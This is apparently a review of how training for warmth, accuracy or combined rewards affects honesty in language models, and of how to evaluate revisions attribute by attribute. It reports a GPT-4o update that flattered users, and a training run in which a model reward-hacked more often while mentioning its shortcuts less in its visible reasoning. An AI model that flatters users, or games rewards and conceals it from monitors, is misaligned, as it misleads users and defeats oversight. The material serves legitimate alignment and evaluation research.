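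The form of the questions also matters. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, and a warm manner can do little to change a choice between fixed options. Ibrahim and colleagues also saw hardly any change on multiple-choice MMLU. Both studies used open-ended questions from TriviaQA, where the results were mixed. The warm versions of Llama and Qwen scored 4 points lower than the versions trained on original answers, while the warm DeepSeek scored 9 points higher. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test was not very informative because the untrained models already sided with the user in 94% to 96% of cases.

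Their conclusion that warmth is not the root cause is therefore stronger than the evidence on larger models supports. Their own prompt tests also found that the warmth instructions from the earlier study lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on TriviaQA from 73.2% to 62.0%. The same instructions raised Llama 3.1 8B's mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because a detailed prompt encouraged it to reason, but lowered its medical reasoning score from 43.4% to 21.7%.

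### Training for warmth and accuracy together

Shi and colleagues then tried to avoid both problems. They assembled 4,803 questions on the same subjects as their tests and assigned a tone to each source of questions. The tone was direct for mathematics, logic and law, and firm for questions that invited false agreement. It was professional for medical and safety questions, and warm only for requests for emotional support. GPT-4o wrote one set of answers in these tones and a second set in a warm tone for every question. Because both sets answered the same questions, any difference between the models trained on them should come from the answers.

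The clearest difference was on MASK's measure of honesty under pressure.

| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models, which supports Ibrahim and colleagues' concern, although the title of Shi and colleagues' paper suggests otherwise. Varying the tone led to higher honesty than uniform warmth in every model, but two models still ended below their starting point. The test had only 125 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

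Elsewhere the losses were mostly small, but with tone matched to subject, Llama's programming score fell from 43% to 32% while its safety score rose by 8 points. Many of the questions came from the training portions of the test datasets, so practice on similar questions may have raised the scores.

Varying the tone made the models somewhat less warm. The researchers trained four small models to rate empathy and used GPT-4o and Gemini as two more judges. Across the six judges and three models, the uniformly warm version scored higher than both the original and the varied version in 17 of 18 comparisons. Five of the six judges rated the varied version of Qwen3 below the untrained model. The method therefore reduces the loss of honesty partly by making the models less warm.

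Emotional questions did not consistently make the warm models worse. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions. Accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29% in the original Llama, which sometimes directed users to crisis services instead of answering, but only from 53% to 49% in the uniformly warm version. Ibrahim and colleagues found the opposite with sadness, which widened the gap. However, Shi's warm version had just been trained on medical questions, which may have protected it.

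Shi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B using reinforcement learning with a reward centred on empathy. In their single run, empathy rose while factual recall and honesty fell, as expected given that the reward largely left them out. Shi and colleagues propose a reward that scores empathy and correctness together, but have not tested one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest the same, and add that developers could train on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as answers by skilled therapists.

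### When more accurate text makes a less accurate model

Warm rewriting was meant to leave the facts unchanged, but training a model on edits that improve the facts can also backfire. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found this in *FLAME* when they trained Llama 2 7B to write short biographies. The model wrote some biographies from memory and others using retrieved documents. The second set was much more accurate, so it seemed like better training material.

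They scored the results with FActScore, which splits a text into single claims and calculates the percentage that Wikipedia supports. Without further training, the model scored 39.1 from memory and 55.4 with documents. The table shows its scores from memory after different kinds of training.

| Training | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Fine-tuning on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
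| Fine-tuning on biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, preferring its own more accurate biographies | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, preferring biographies written with documents | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

In the last row, every preferred biography came from the more accurate source, yet the model made about 60% more false claims after training than before. Lin and colleagues attribute this to facts in the documents that the model did not know. It could not learn them all from 500 biographies, but it could learn to write as if it knew such facts. When asked about other people, it gave similar details and got many of them wrong.

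The same could happen with revised answers. Suppose an editor with access to medical records improves the dizziness answer by adding the exact share of patients who become dizzy. The edit helps readers of that answer, but a model trained on thousands of such edits may start giving exact percentages whether or not it has learned the correct figures. Checking the edits against the facts would not reveal this risk, because the risk depends on what the model has already learned.

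Lin and colleagues then studied standard instruction training on Llama 2 70B. They fine-tuned the model on 3,200 answers written by people, had the fine-tuned model rate its own answers to further instructions, and used DPO to train it to prefer the higher-rated ones. They argue that both fine-tuning and DPO can encourage false claims, fine-tuning because it introduces unfamiliar facts, and DPO because a single reward tends to favour long, detailed answers and gives too little weight to accuracy.

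Their remedy, FLAME, changes both steps.

1. A model sorts the instructions by whether they call for a factual answer. A request for a brief history of coffee does, while one for a story about a pig on the moon doesn't.
2. For factual instructions, the developers replace the human answers with ones that the untrained model wrote after seeing a few examples. Other instructions keep their human answers.
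3. During DPO, a separate reward model splits each factual answer into claims, checks them against retrieved documents and calculates the share that is correct. The answers with the highest and lowest shares form an additional training pair.
4. The program discards such a pair if the two answers differ too much in how well they follow the instruction.

FLAME scored 5.6 points higher on FActScore than the standard procedure. On a general instruction test, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the standard model's in 51.2% of comparisons, so the gain in accuracy did not visibly reduce helpfulness. Part of the gain came from giving less information about unfamiliar subjects, much as selective abstraction does within a single answer. The models are now old, but the results show that developers cannot judge training text by its accuracy alone.

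### Changing the reward instead of the text

In the warmth study and the biography experiments, researchers chose or rewrote the text that a model learned from. OpenAI and Google have described two cases in which a model got worse because of its reward. In those cases, the models wrote their own answers, which nobody edited, and training reinforced the ones that scored well. The cases show that training on a score can degrade an attribute the score measures poorly, but they aren't evidence of how faithful a rewrite is.

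#### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including more recent data and better use of feedback and memory.

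One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights.

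Changes that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 3 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 1.2 points in the flattering answer's favour. With any one change, the candid answer still leads by 1.8 points, so testing each change separately would not reveal the problem. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.6 points, and training starts to favour it.

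OpenAI tested the combined update before release. Its automated evaluations found no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user signals, and later called this the wrong decision. User approval was a particularly weak check because the new reward had trained the model to win the same kind of approval. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and treat problems in areas such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release.

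#### Training pressure on written reasoning

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. The quoted passage concerns reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. The scoring in this run had access to the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer, so training put direct pressure on that reasoning.

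During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46.

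In a comparable control run, the scoring was done without access to the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that scoring the reasoning, rather than training in general, caused the model to stop mentioning them.

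## Judging a revision one attribute at a time

OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update because none of them measured it. To find a loss like this, an evaluator has to score each attribute separately and compare each revision with the draft it came from. The loss can still go unnoticed if polished wording sways the judge's accuracy score, or if the sample is too small.

### Comparing each draft with its revision

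A paired evaluation works as follows.

1. The evaluator pairs each draft with its revision, and adds the user's request and any source that the text relies on.
2. A program removes every sign of which is which and shows the two versions as Text A and Text B, in random order.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a model, says which version is better on one attribute and by how much, or calls a tie.
4. The judge, or a second person if the judge is human, compares the pair in the opposite order. If the two verdicts conflict, the program records a tie.
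5. The evaluator repeats steps 2 to 4 for every other attribute, each in a new session, so that earlier verdicts can't influence later ones.
6. For each attribute, the evaluator reports the mean change, the shares of edits that gained, tied and lost, and the number of missing verdicts.

Belem and colleagues measured certainty in a similar way. This approach measures an edit's whole effect on each attribute, whereas RATE isolates the effect of one attribute on a reward model's score.

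Hiding which version is the revision matters because labels can affect judges' scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores rose by 0.30 points when a label named it as the author and fell by 0.34 when the label named someone else, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). In a second experiment, on research proposals, labels raised the scores for novelty and excitement but lowered those for feasibility. A label such as "revised version" could therefore make an edit seem to improve one attribute and worsen another when it didn't. Labels affect people too. In one test from *The human-authorship halo* (2025), about three quarters of both human and AI evaluators preferred an AI-written story when they saw no labels, but only about half did when they saw accurate ones. Each figure comes from fewer than 40 evaluators.

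The order also has to be random. *JudgeSense* (2026) describes a test in which a fixed rotation of prompts happened to match the alternation of right and wrong answers. A judge that always gave the same answer would have seemed to favour certain prompts. In the same project, one judge declined to answer a quarter of the questions about relevance, while another declined none. Verdicts are therefore not missing at random, and ignoring the missing ones can bias the result.

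Judging both versions in one session avoids differences in strictness. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000. The strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average, although all 12 agreed about equally well with human scores. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the same essays lost 133 points. A developer who scored drafts with the older version and revisions with the newer one would mistake this for damage. The wording of the prompt matters as well. When models marked answers right or wrong, a more detailed prompt made them 28.9 percentage points less lenient, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*

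The mean score can rise even when revision lowers more scores than it raises. Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, had models correct summaries that might not match their source documents. When Llama 2 followed feedback from the model SelFee, GPT-4's mean rating for factual consistency rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. But when GPT-4 compared the versions side by side, it scored 7% of the revisions higher than the drafts and 14% lower. The two results come from separate scorings, which may explain some of the conflict. A few large gains can also outweigh many small losses in a mean.

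### When one quality colours the score for another

Researchers who study exams use the word "halo" for a rater's overall impression when it influences the scores for separate qualities. If a judge likes edit A's style and therefore scores its honesty too generously, the loss of honesty won't show in the separate scores or the total.

Model judges often give nearly the same verdict on every quality. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four older models compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style in one pass. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93. Scores that move together so closely can hardly reveal a trade-off, though they don't prove a halo effect, in which a judge's impression of one quality influences its scores on the others, because a good answer is often good in several ways.

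Sunkavalli separated halo from real quality by fitting a statistical model that accounts for how good each essay is and how strict each judge is. The halo figure is the correlation that remains between a judge's scores for different skills. It averaged 0.26 across the 12 judge models and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

Trained human raters may be no better than models at judging attributes separately. On one set of English essays, the models' median halo was 0.19, while the human raters' figures were 0.36 and 0.47. On a second set, the models' median was 0.37, and the human raters' figures were 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier comparison suggested that the models were worse, but it used different exams for models and people. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved because the figures depend heavily on how the analysis is set up.

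When six of the cheaper models scored each skill in a separate call, halo fell in five of them, and the median across all six fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Feuer and colleagues found that scoring criteria separately changed the scores a great deal but left the ranking of the competing AI models the same. These findings are compatible because a ranking averages over hundreds of answers, while halo affects the scores of each answer.

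An evaluator can also tell the judge what to ignore. In a prompt for judging fluency, *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instructs the judge not to penalise false claims or consider whether the answer sounds formal. Such instructions may not be enough. The review *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites evidence that models often follow their own understanding of a criterion and confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance.

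### Rubrics, checklists and what they miss

A rubric describes what a judge should look for, and a checklist breaks this into yes-or-no questions. A checklist for the dizziness answer might cover whether the revision advises against stopping the tablets, recommends standing up slowly and says when to call a doctor. Edit C fails the first two questions. Edit A presents a possible cause as a fact but still passes all three, because none of the questions is about certainty.

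A question about certainty would help only if the judge detected the change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They made small edits to claims and had seven model judges assess whether each version was stronger than its evidence supported. Three people had labelled the edits, and the researchers kept those that most of the labellers agreed had the intended effect. The first four edits in the table should change the verdict, and the last three should not.

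| Edit | Verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Extending the claim to another field | 44.5% |
| Removing a condition | 37.9% |
| Adding an intensifier | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge | 21.0% |
| Reordering clauses | 8.4% |
| Changing the register | 5.3% |
| Changing the format | 2.9% |

The judges rarely reacted to changes in form, but they also missed about four in five hedge removals, the kind of change edit A makes. They may have noticed more than the table shows, because the researchers used a cut-off to convert each judge's graded score into a verdict, and a small change in the score often left the verdict the same. A side-by-side comparison could detect more of these changes.

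Judges may also pay too little attention to the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept health conversations and answers the same but reversed the meaning of the criterion, which should have reversed the verdict. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. A small model, Mistral 7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and some of them may not have been true opposites.

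Adding more AI judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave several AI judges 5,003 rubric questions that people had already answered. One judge, Jev, is a classifier that returns probabilities without explanations, so its errors might have differed from those of language models. But on the errors Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. The result was similar whether the language models read one criterion at a time or the whole rubric. Part of the overlap could come from the human labels, since raters may have followed conventions the rubric didn't state.

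Judges seem to do better when they can check an answer against something outside it. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested how faithfully seven judges followed the wording of a rating scale. Six did worst on coherence or relevance and best on consistency with a source text, but the seventh, GPT-5.4, did worst on consistency.

### Checking facts one by one

A judge can check factual accuracy against an outside source. FActScore, the 2023 method that Lin and colleagues used on biographies, checks each claim, or atomic fact, separately against Wikipedia. SAFE, a 2024 successor, uses Google search results instead. *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) combines elements of both.

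1. A model splits the answer into sentences and then into atomic statements, and rewrites each statement so that it makes sense on its own.
2. For each statement, the model writes a search query.
3. A search program finds relevant passages in Wikipedia. The program can repeat steps 2 and 3 to gather more.
4. The model decides whether the passages support the statement.

Researchers still use this approach, as Goren and colleagues did in 2026.

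The share of supported statements is called precision. A model can easily get a high score by making only one statement, the one it is surest of. Huang and Chen therefore also use F1@K, which assumes that the user wants at least K statements:

precision = supported statements ÷ all statements

recall@K = all statements ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall@K ÷ (precision + recall@K)

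Suppose a draft makes 20 statements, 16 of them supported. One revision keeps only 8 statements, all supported. Another keeps the same 8 and adds 12 unsupported ones. The last column shows recall when only supported statements count.

| Version | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | F1@20 | F1@20, stricter recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Short revision | 8 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
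| Padded revision | 8 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

The short revision would score best on precision alone, although it drops half of the supported facts. F1@20 shows the loss, but under Huang and Chen's definition the padded revision scores as well as the short one, because unsupported statements count towards recall. The stricter version corrects this. K also needs to suit the task. Huang and Chen set it to 100 because they asked models for as much detail as possible. For a revision, the number of statements in the draft would be a natural choice.

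These scores have other limits. As in Goren and colleagues' tests, true but obscure statements can count as unsupported. If the splitting step turns "the tablets may be causing the dizziness" into "the tablets cause the dizziness", the program checks a claim that the answer never made. F1@K measures how many facts a revision contains without checking whether they match those in the draft. A revision could replace a dose with the year the drug was approved and keep the same score.

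### What an edit gained and what it kept

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, proposed scoring an edit on two measures at once. Their system, RARR, searches the web for evidence about an answer and revises the answer only where the evidence disagrees with it. The first measure, attribution, is the average share of sentences in the revision that the evidence fully supports. The second, preservation, is how much of the original survives:

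P = I × max(1 − d/L, 0)

Here I is 1 if human annotators say the revision completely preserves the draft's intent, and 0 otherwise. The distance d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the revision, and L is the length of the draft. Without the second measure, an editor could get perfect attribution by replacing the whole answer with a passage from a source.

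The researchers also combine attribution (A) and preservation (P) in a harmonic mean, 2AP ÷ (A + P), which is low if either score is low. The table shows the results for three systems that revised answers to factual questions.

| System | Attribution before | Attribution after | Intent kept | Preservation | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 16.0% | 10.4% | 17.1% |
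| LaMDA | 18.3% | 30.4% | 26.0% | 21.1% | 24.9% |
| RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 90.0% | 83.1% | 57.0% |

Anyone who looked only at attribution would choose EFEC, which also had the highest attribution after editing on the two other kinds of text in the study. But EFEC often achieved this by deleting most of the answer. One draft said who had led an Indian pay commission, when the commission was created and, wrongly, that it reported in 2016. EFEC kept only the year the commission was created. RARR changed 2016 to 2015 and left the rest unchanged. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because EFEC's developers had trained it on single sentences and LaMDA's developers had not designed it to preserve text.

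A perfect edit would score below 100% for preservation, because correcting a mistake changes the text. When Gao and colleagues edited 30 answers by hand until the evidence supported everything in them, the edited answers scored 88% for preservation.

The distance measure is also a poor guide to meaning. Changing "may be causing" to "are causing" in the dizziness draft takes four single-character edits in 277 characters, so that part of the formula gives 0.99. Only the annotators, judging intent, could catch the change in meaning. If a second instruction can undo an edit, a round-trip test measures preservation without annotators.

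A revision can also make an answer match a source but become less accurate. RARR changed a correct statement that a crime series had aired on NBC because it found a page advertising the series on MeTV, which was showing repeats. Other corrections damaged an answer's logic. One draft said that Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number to four but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand. The revisions improved the extraction of correct short answers from responses to factual questions by roughly 5%, but slightly lowered accuracy on questions that required reasoning. Developers still compare newer systems with RARR, as in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025).

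### How many edits to check

Even a perfect judge can miss a rare loss in a small sample. If 2% of rewrites lose a fact, the chance that a random check of 50 finds none of them is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36%. To bring this below 5%, the evaluator would need to check 149 rewrites, about three times as many as Ibrahim and colleagues did.

An imperfect judge makes a rare fault much harder to find. Suppose that 2% of rewrites drop a hedge and that the judge detects 21% of these, as in Chen and colleagues' test. The judge then detects a dropped hedge in only 0.42% of rewrites, and a check of 50 rewrites finds none 81% of the time. It would take 712 rewrites to bring that risk below 5%.

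The few real losses are also hard to find among false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 rewrites drop a hedge and the other 980 only change the register, then at the rates Chen and colleagues measured, the judge's verdict would change for about four of the 20 and about 52 of the 980. Someone who reread only those 56 rewrites would find four of the dropped hedges and miss the other 16.

Testing several attributes creates more false alarms. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of reporting a loss when there is none. If an edit harms nothing and the evaluator runs four independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

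1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185

or 18.5%. With ten attributes, as in Self-Refine's dialogue score, it is 40%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Four tests at the 1.25% level give a false alarm 4.9% of the time, but they also need a larger sample to detect the same loss. Halo would make the tests less independent and usually lower the false-alarm rate, though it would also hide real losses.

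### Showing each change to a person

For *Beyond the Chat* (2023), Laban, Vig and colleagues surveyed 64 professionals about how they edit with chatbots. Most copied changes into their own draft by hand, but 17% said they used the chatbot's version unchanged.

InkSync is an editor that shows each suggested change inside the document, with deletions in red and additions in green. The writer accepts or dismisses each change separately. If a suggestion adds information, InkSync displays a warning and offers search queries for checking the new information. Someone else can later review all the text that came from the model.

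To test the warnings, Laban and colleagues had 35 people customise travel agency emails and deliberately made the system suggest false details about half the time. Participants kept 23.4% of the inaccurate suggestions out of their emails without the warnings and search queries, and 43.5% with them. When a participant also reviewed the finished email, the two stages together prevented or detected 73% of the errors. Participants seem to have tried the version with warnings second, so practice may explain part of the improvement. They had only five minutes for each email, and checking one suggestion took 44 seconds on average.

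Showing the changes therefore helped, but more than a quarter of the errors still got through, even though participants had reason to expect them. The warnings also apply only to new information. If a model suggested deleting "may", InkSync would show the deletion in red but probably wouldn't warn the writer that the claim had changed.

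## Rules for combining scores and accepting edits

Even with a separate score for each attribute, a program still needs a rule for deciding which revision to keep. It can combine the scores in several ways, or reject any edit that makes one attribute much worse. The choice of rule can change which edit the program keeps, even when the scores are the same.

### Five rules applied to the dizziness answer

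A floor rule rejects an edit if any attribute falls by more than a set amount, regardless of the total score. In the table, the limit is 0.05, and the last row shows each edit's largest fall from the draft.

| Rule | Draft | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all four | 0.650 | 0.725 | 0.700 | 0.675 | A |
| Product of all four | 0.168 | 0.265 | 0.234 | 0.160 | A |
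| Helpfulness × safety | 0.420 | 0.490 | 0.4875 | 0.333 | A |
| Lowest score | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.35 | A and B tie |
| Floor (largest fall) | – | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 | B |

Multiplying the scores penalises a very low score more than averaging does. It rejects edit C because gains of 36% in safety and 20% in style don't make up for a 42% loss of helpfulness. But edit A still wins, since its 80% gain in style outweighs a 25% loss of honesty.

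The product of helpfulness and safety leaves out honesty, so it also favours edit A, by a very small margin. If style were dropped from the four-way product, leaving three scores including honesty, edit B would win with 0.390, ahead of the draft at 0.336 and edit A at 0.294.

Under the lowest-score rule, each version's overall score is the score of its weakest attribute. Edits A and B tie, although edit A is weakest on honesty and edit B is weakest on style, which matters less. Breaking the tie by the average or the second-lowest score would favour edit A.

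Only the floor rule singles out edit B, because it limits how far a score can fall below the draft's. A minimum standard of 0.60 for every attribute would accept edit A. The floor rule also works only if someone has scored honesty, because edit A loses nothing on the other three attributes. A rule can protect only the attributes it includes, and how much it protects them depends on its form.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

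OpenAI used a product in training GPT-5, as *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* explains. Earlier models had learned to decide from the user's request whether to comply or refuse. When someone asked how to ignite a firework compound from a distance, OpenAI's o3 model answered in full if the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same information. The new method, safe-completion training, scores the answer instead:

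r = h × s

Here s is safety, from 0 (a severe violation of OpenAI's policy) to 1 (full compliance), and h is helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. GPT-5 withheld the figures for igniting the compound but pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

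With this formula, an answer with a severe violation scores zero, however helpful it is. An average would give a fully helpful but dangerous answer 0.5, the same as a safe but useless one. For milder violations, a gain in helpfulness can still offset a loss of safety.

OpenAI used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT to compare two versions of a model that differed only in whether they had refusal training or safe-completion training. The safe-completion version gave safer answers when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe answers when the intent was clearly harmless or clearly malicious. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. However, the grading instructions gave a plain refusal the lowest mark, so part of that gain comes from how the graders defined helpfulness.

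Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, provided a more independent check. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the other version, and found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. In a footnote, the researchers report a small loss of safety on malicious requests about illegal activity, though they think the additional failures were probably less serious.

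GPT-5 also scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training method may explain only part of these differences.

None of these experiments compares a product with a sum, but Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 model with each in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*. On three sets of prompts, the average of helpfulness and harmlessness differed by at most 0.01 between the two. In a test on science questions, one model followed the required format more often when trained with the sum than with the product (77% against 38%), but another did so more often with the product (28% against 17%). The results don't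 favour either rule in general.

### Training with a limit on harm

Another approach is to maximise helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues were the first to apply this to training a language model on human preferences, in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They asked crowdworkers to compare answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model R on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model C on the harmlessness judgments. A cost above zero means the answer is harmful.

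Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. The researchers considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

The constant d makes the limit stricter or looser. Training then maximises

average R − λ × (average C + d)

and adjusts λ as it goes. If the model exceeds the limit, λ rises and harm costs more. Once the model is safe enough, λ falls and training concentrates on helpfulness. At any given moment this is still a weighted sum, but the weight responds to how much harm the model is doing.

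Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, an early open model, through three rounds of this training, and collected new hostile prompts before the second and third. The share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges found the answers more helpful. For comparison, the researchers trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and moderate weights still did worse than the adjustable λ.

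Asking about helpfulness and safety separately also made the human judgments more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they gave one overall preference.

A limit on the average harm score lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give the example of two answers with harm scores of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, although the second answer is harmful. In one experiment, they started with a model that met the average limit even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with that limit did not make the model safer.

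The remedy is to replace each cost with max(C, 0), so that a safe answer counts as zero, however safe it is. The two costs become 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so training still penalises the harmful answer. This reduced the number of unsafe answers, but a penalty during training cannot guarantee that every later answer will be safe.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no probabilistic guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit, and proposes a method that does. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text. All of these limits apply to harm, so developers would need a separate cost model and limit to protect honesty in the same way.

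### When different scores become the same training signal

Many developers now train models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the program calculates an advantage for each:

advantage = (answer's total reward − group's average total) ÷ group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that computing advantages from a total of several rewards loses information. Suppose there are two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the answers' totals are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, and so do totals of 1 and 2. When the other answer earns nothing, an answer that earns both rewards therefore gets no stronger a signal than one that earns a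 single reward.

GDPO normalises each reward within the group, then adds the normalised rewards. Totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and +1.41, because the second answer scores higher on both rewards. Totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and +0.71. A final step rescales these sums across the whole training batch without changing their order.

The next table treats the draft and the three edits of the dizziness answer as one group.

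| Version | Advantage with GRPO | Advantage with GDPO, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | −1.16 | −0.84 |
| Edit A | +1.16 | +0.12 |
| Edit B | +0.39 | +0.48 |
| Edit C | −0.39 | +0.23 |

Edit B now comes first because dividing each attribute by its spread removes the extra influence style had from varying the most. But the result depends on which versions are in the group. If the group contained only edits A and B, each would lead on two attributes, and both would have an advantage of zero.

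#### What GDPO improved

Liu, Dong and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems.

| Model | Before training | After GRPO | After GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

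GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO on all three models and left fewer answers over the length limit, but every model's accuracy ended below its starting point. On the other four mathematics tests, accuracy usually rose.

Lowering the weight on length did not reliably help. On DeepSeek-R1-7B, reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many answers were too long, because a short answer is much easier to produce than a correct one. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. With this condition and GDPO, accuracy on AIME reached 57.7%, above the starting point. The share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%.

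The condition works like a floor during training. In the dizziness example, a program could count style only if honesty was at least 0.75. Edit A's average would then drop to 0.50, below the draft's 0.65, and edit B would be chosen.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, applied GDPO to graded scores. GRPO has the same problem with these scores, because it gives the same signal to any two combinations with the same total. They trained models to describe images and scored the captions for correctness, coverage and language. CapRL, an earlier model trained only for usefulness, gained 12.6 points on a test of how well captions help answer questions. But it lost 16.6 points in comparisons of overall quality, and its captions grew from 131 to 403 tokens. When trained with all three scores, the same base model gained 5.0 points on the question-answering test and 30.2 in the quality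 comparisons.

#### Criticism of GDPO

GDPO still adds the normalised rewards, so opposing signals can cancel. Liu, Dong and colleagues describe three answers in which the first two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. With equal weights, the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and add up to zero for every answer, although they say that GDPO would produce a signal here.

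Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, respond to this cancellation by discarding conflicted answers. Their strict filter removes any answer that is above the group average on one reward and below it on another. A softer filter measures how much of the signal survives the addition:

|sum of the weighted advantages| ÷ sum of their absolute values

It keeps an answer if the result is above a threshold. The strict filter generally did better with two rewards, but the softer one led to higher accuracy with three, probably because more rewards create more minor disagreements. Accuracy gains over GDPO on a tool-use test were mostly small, about one to three percentage points, and results on that test often varied by several points between runs.

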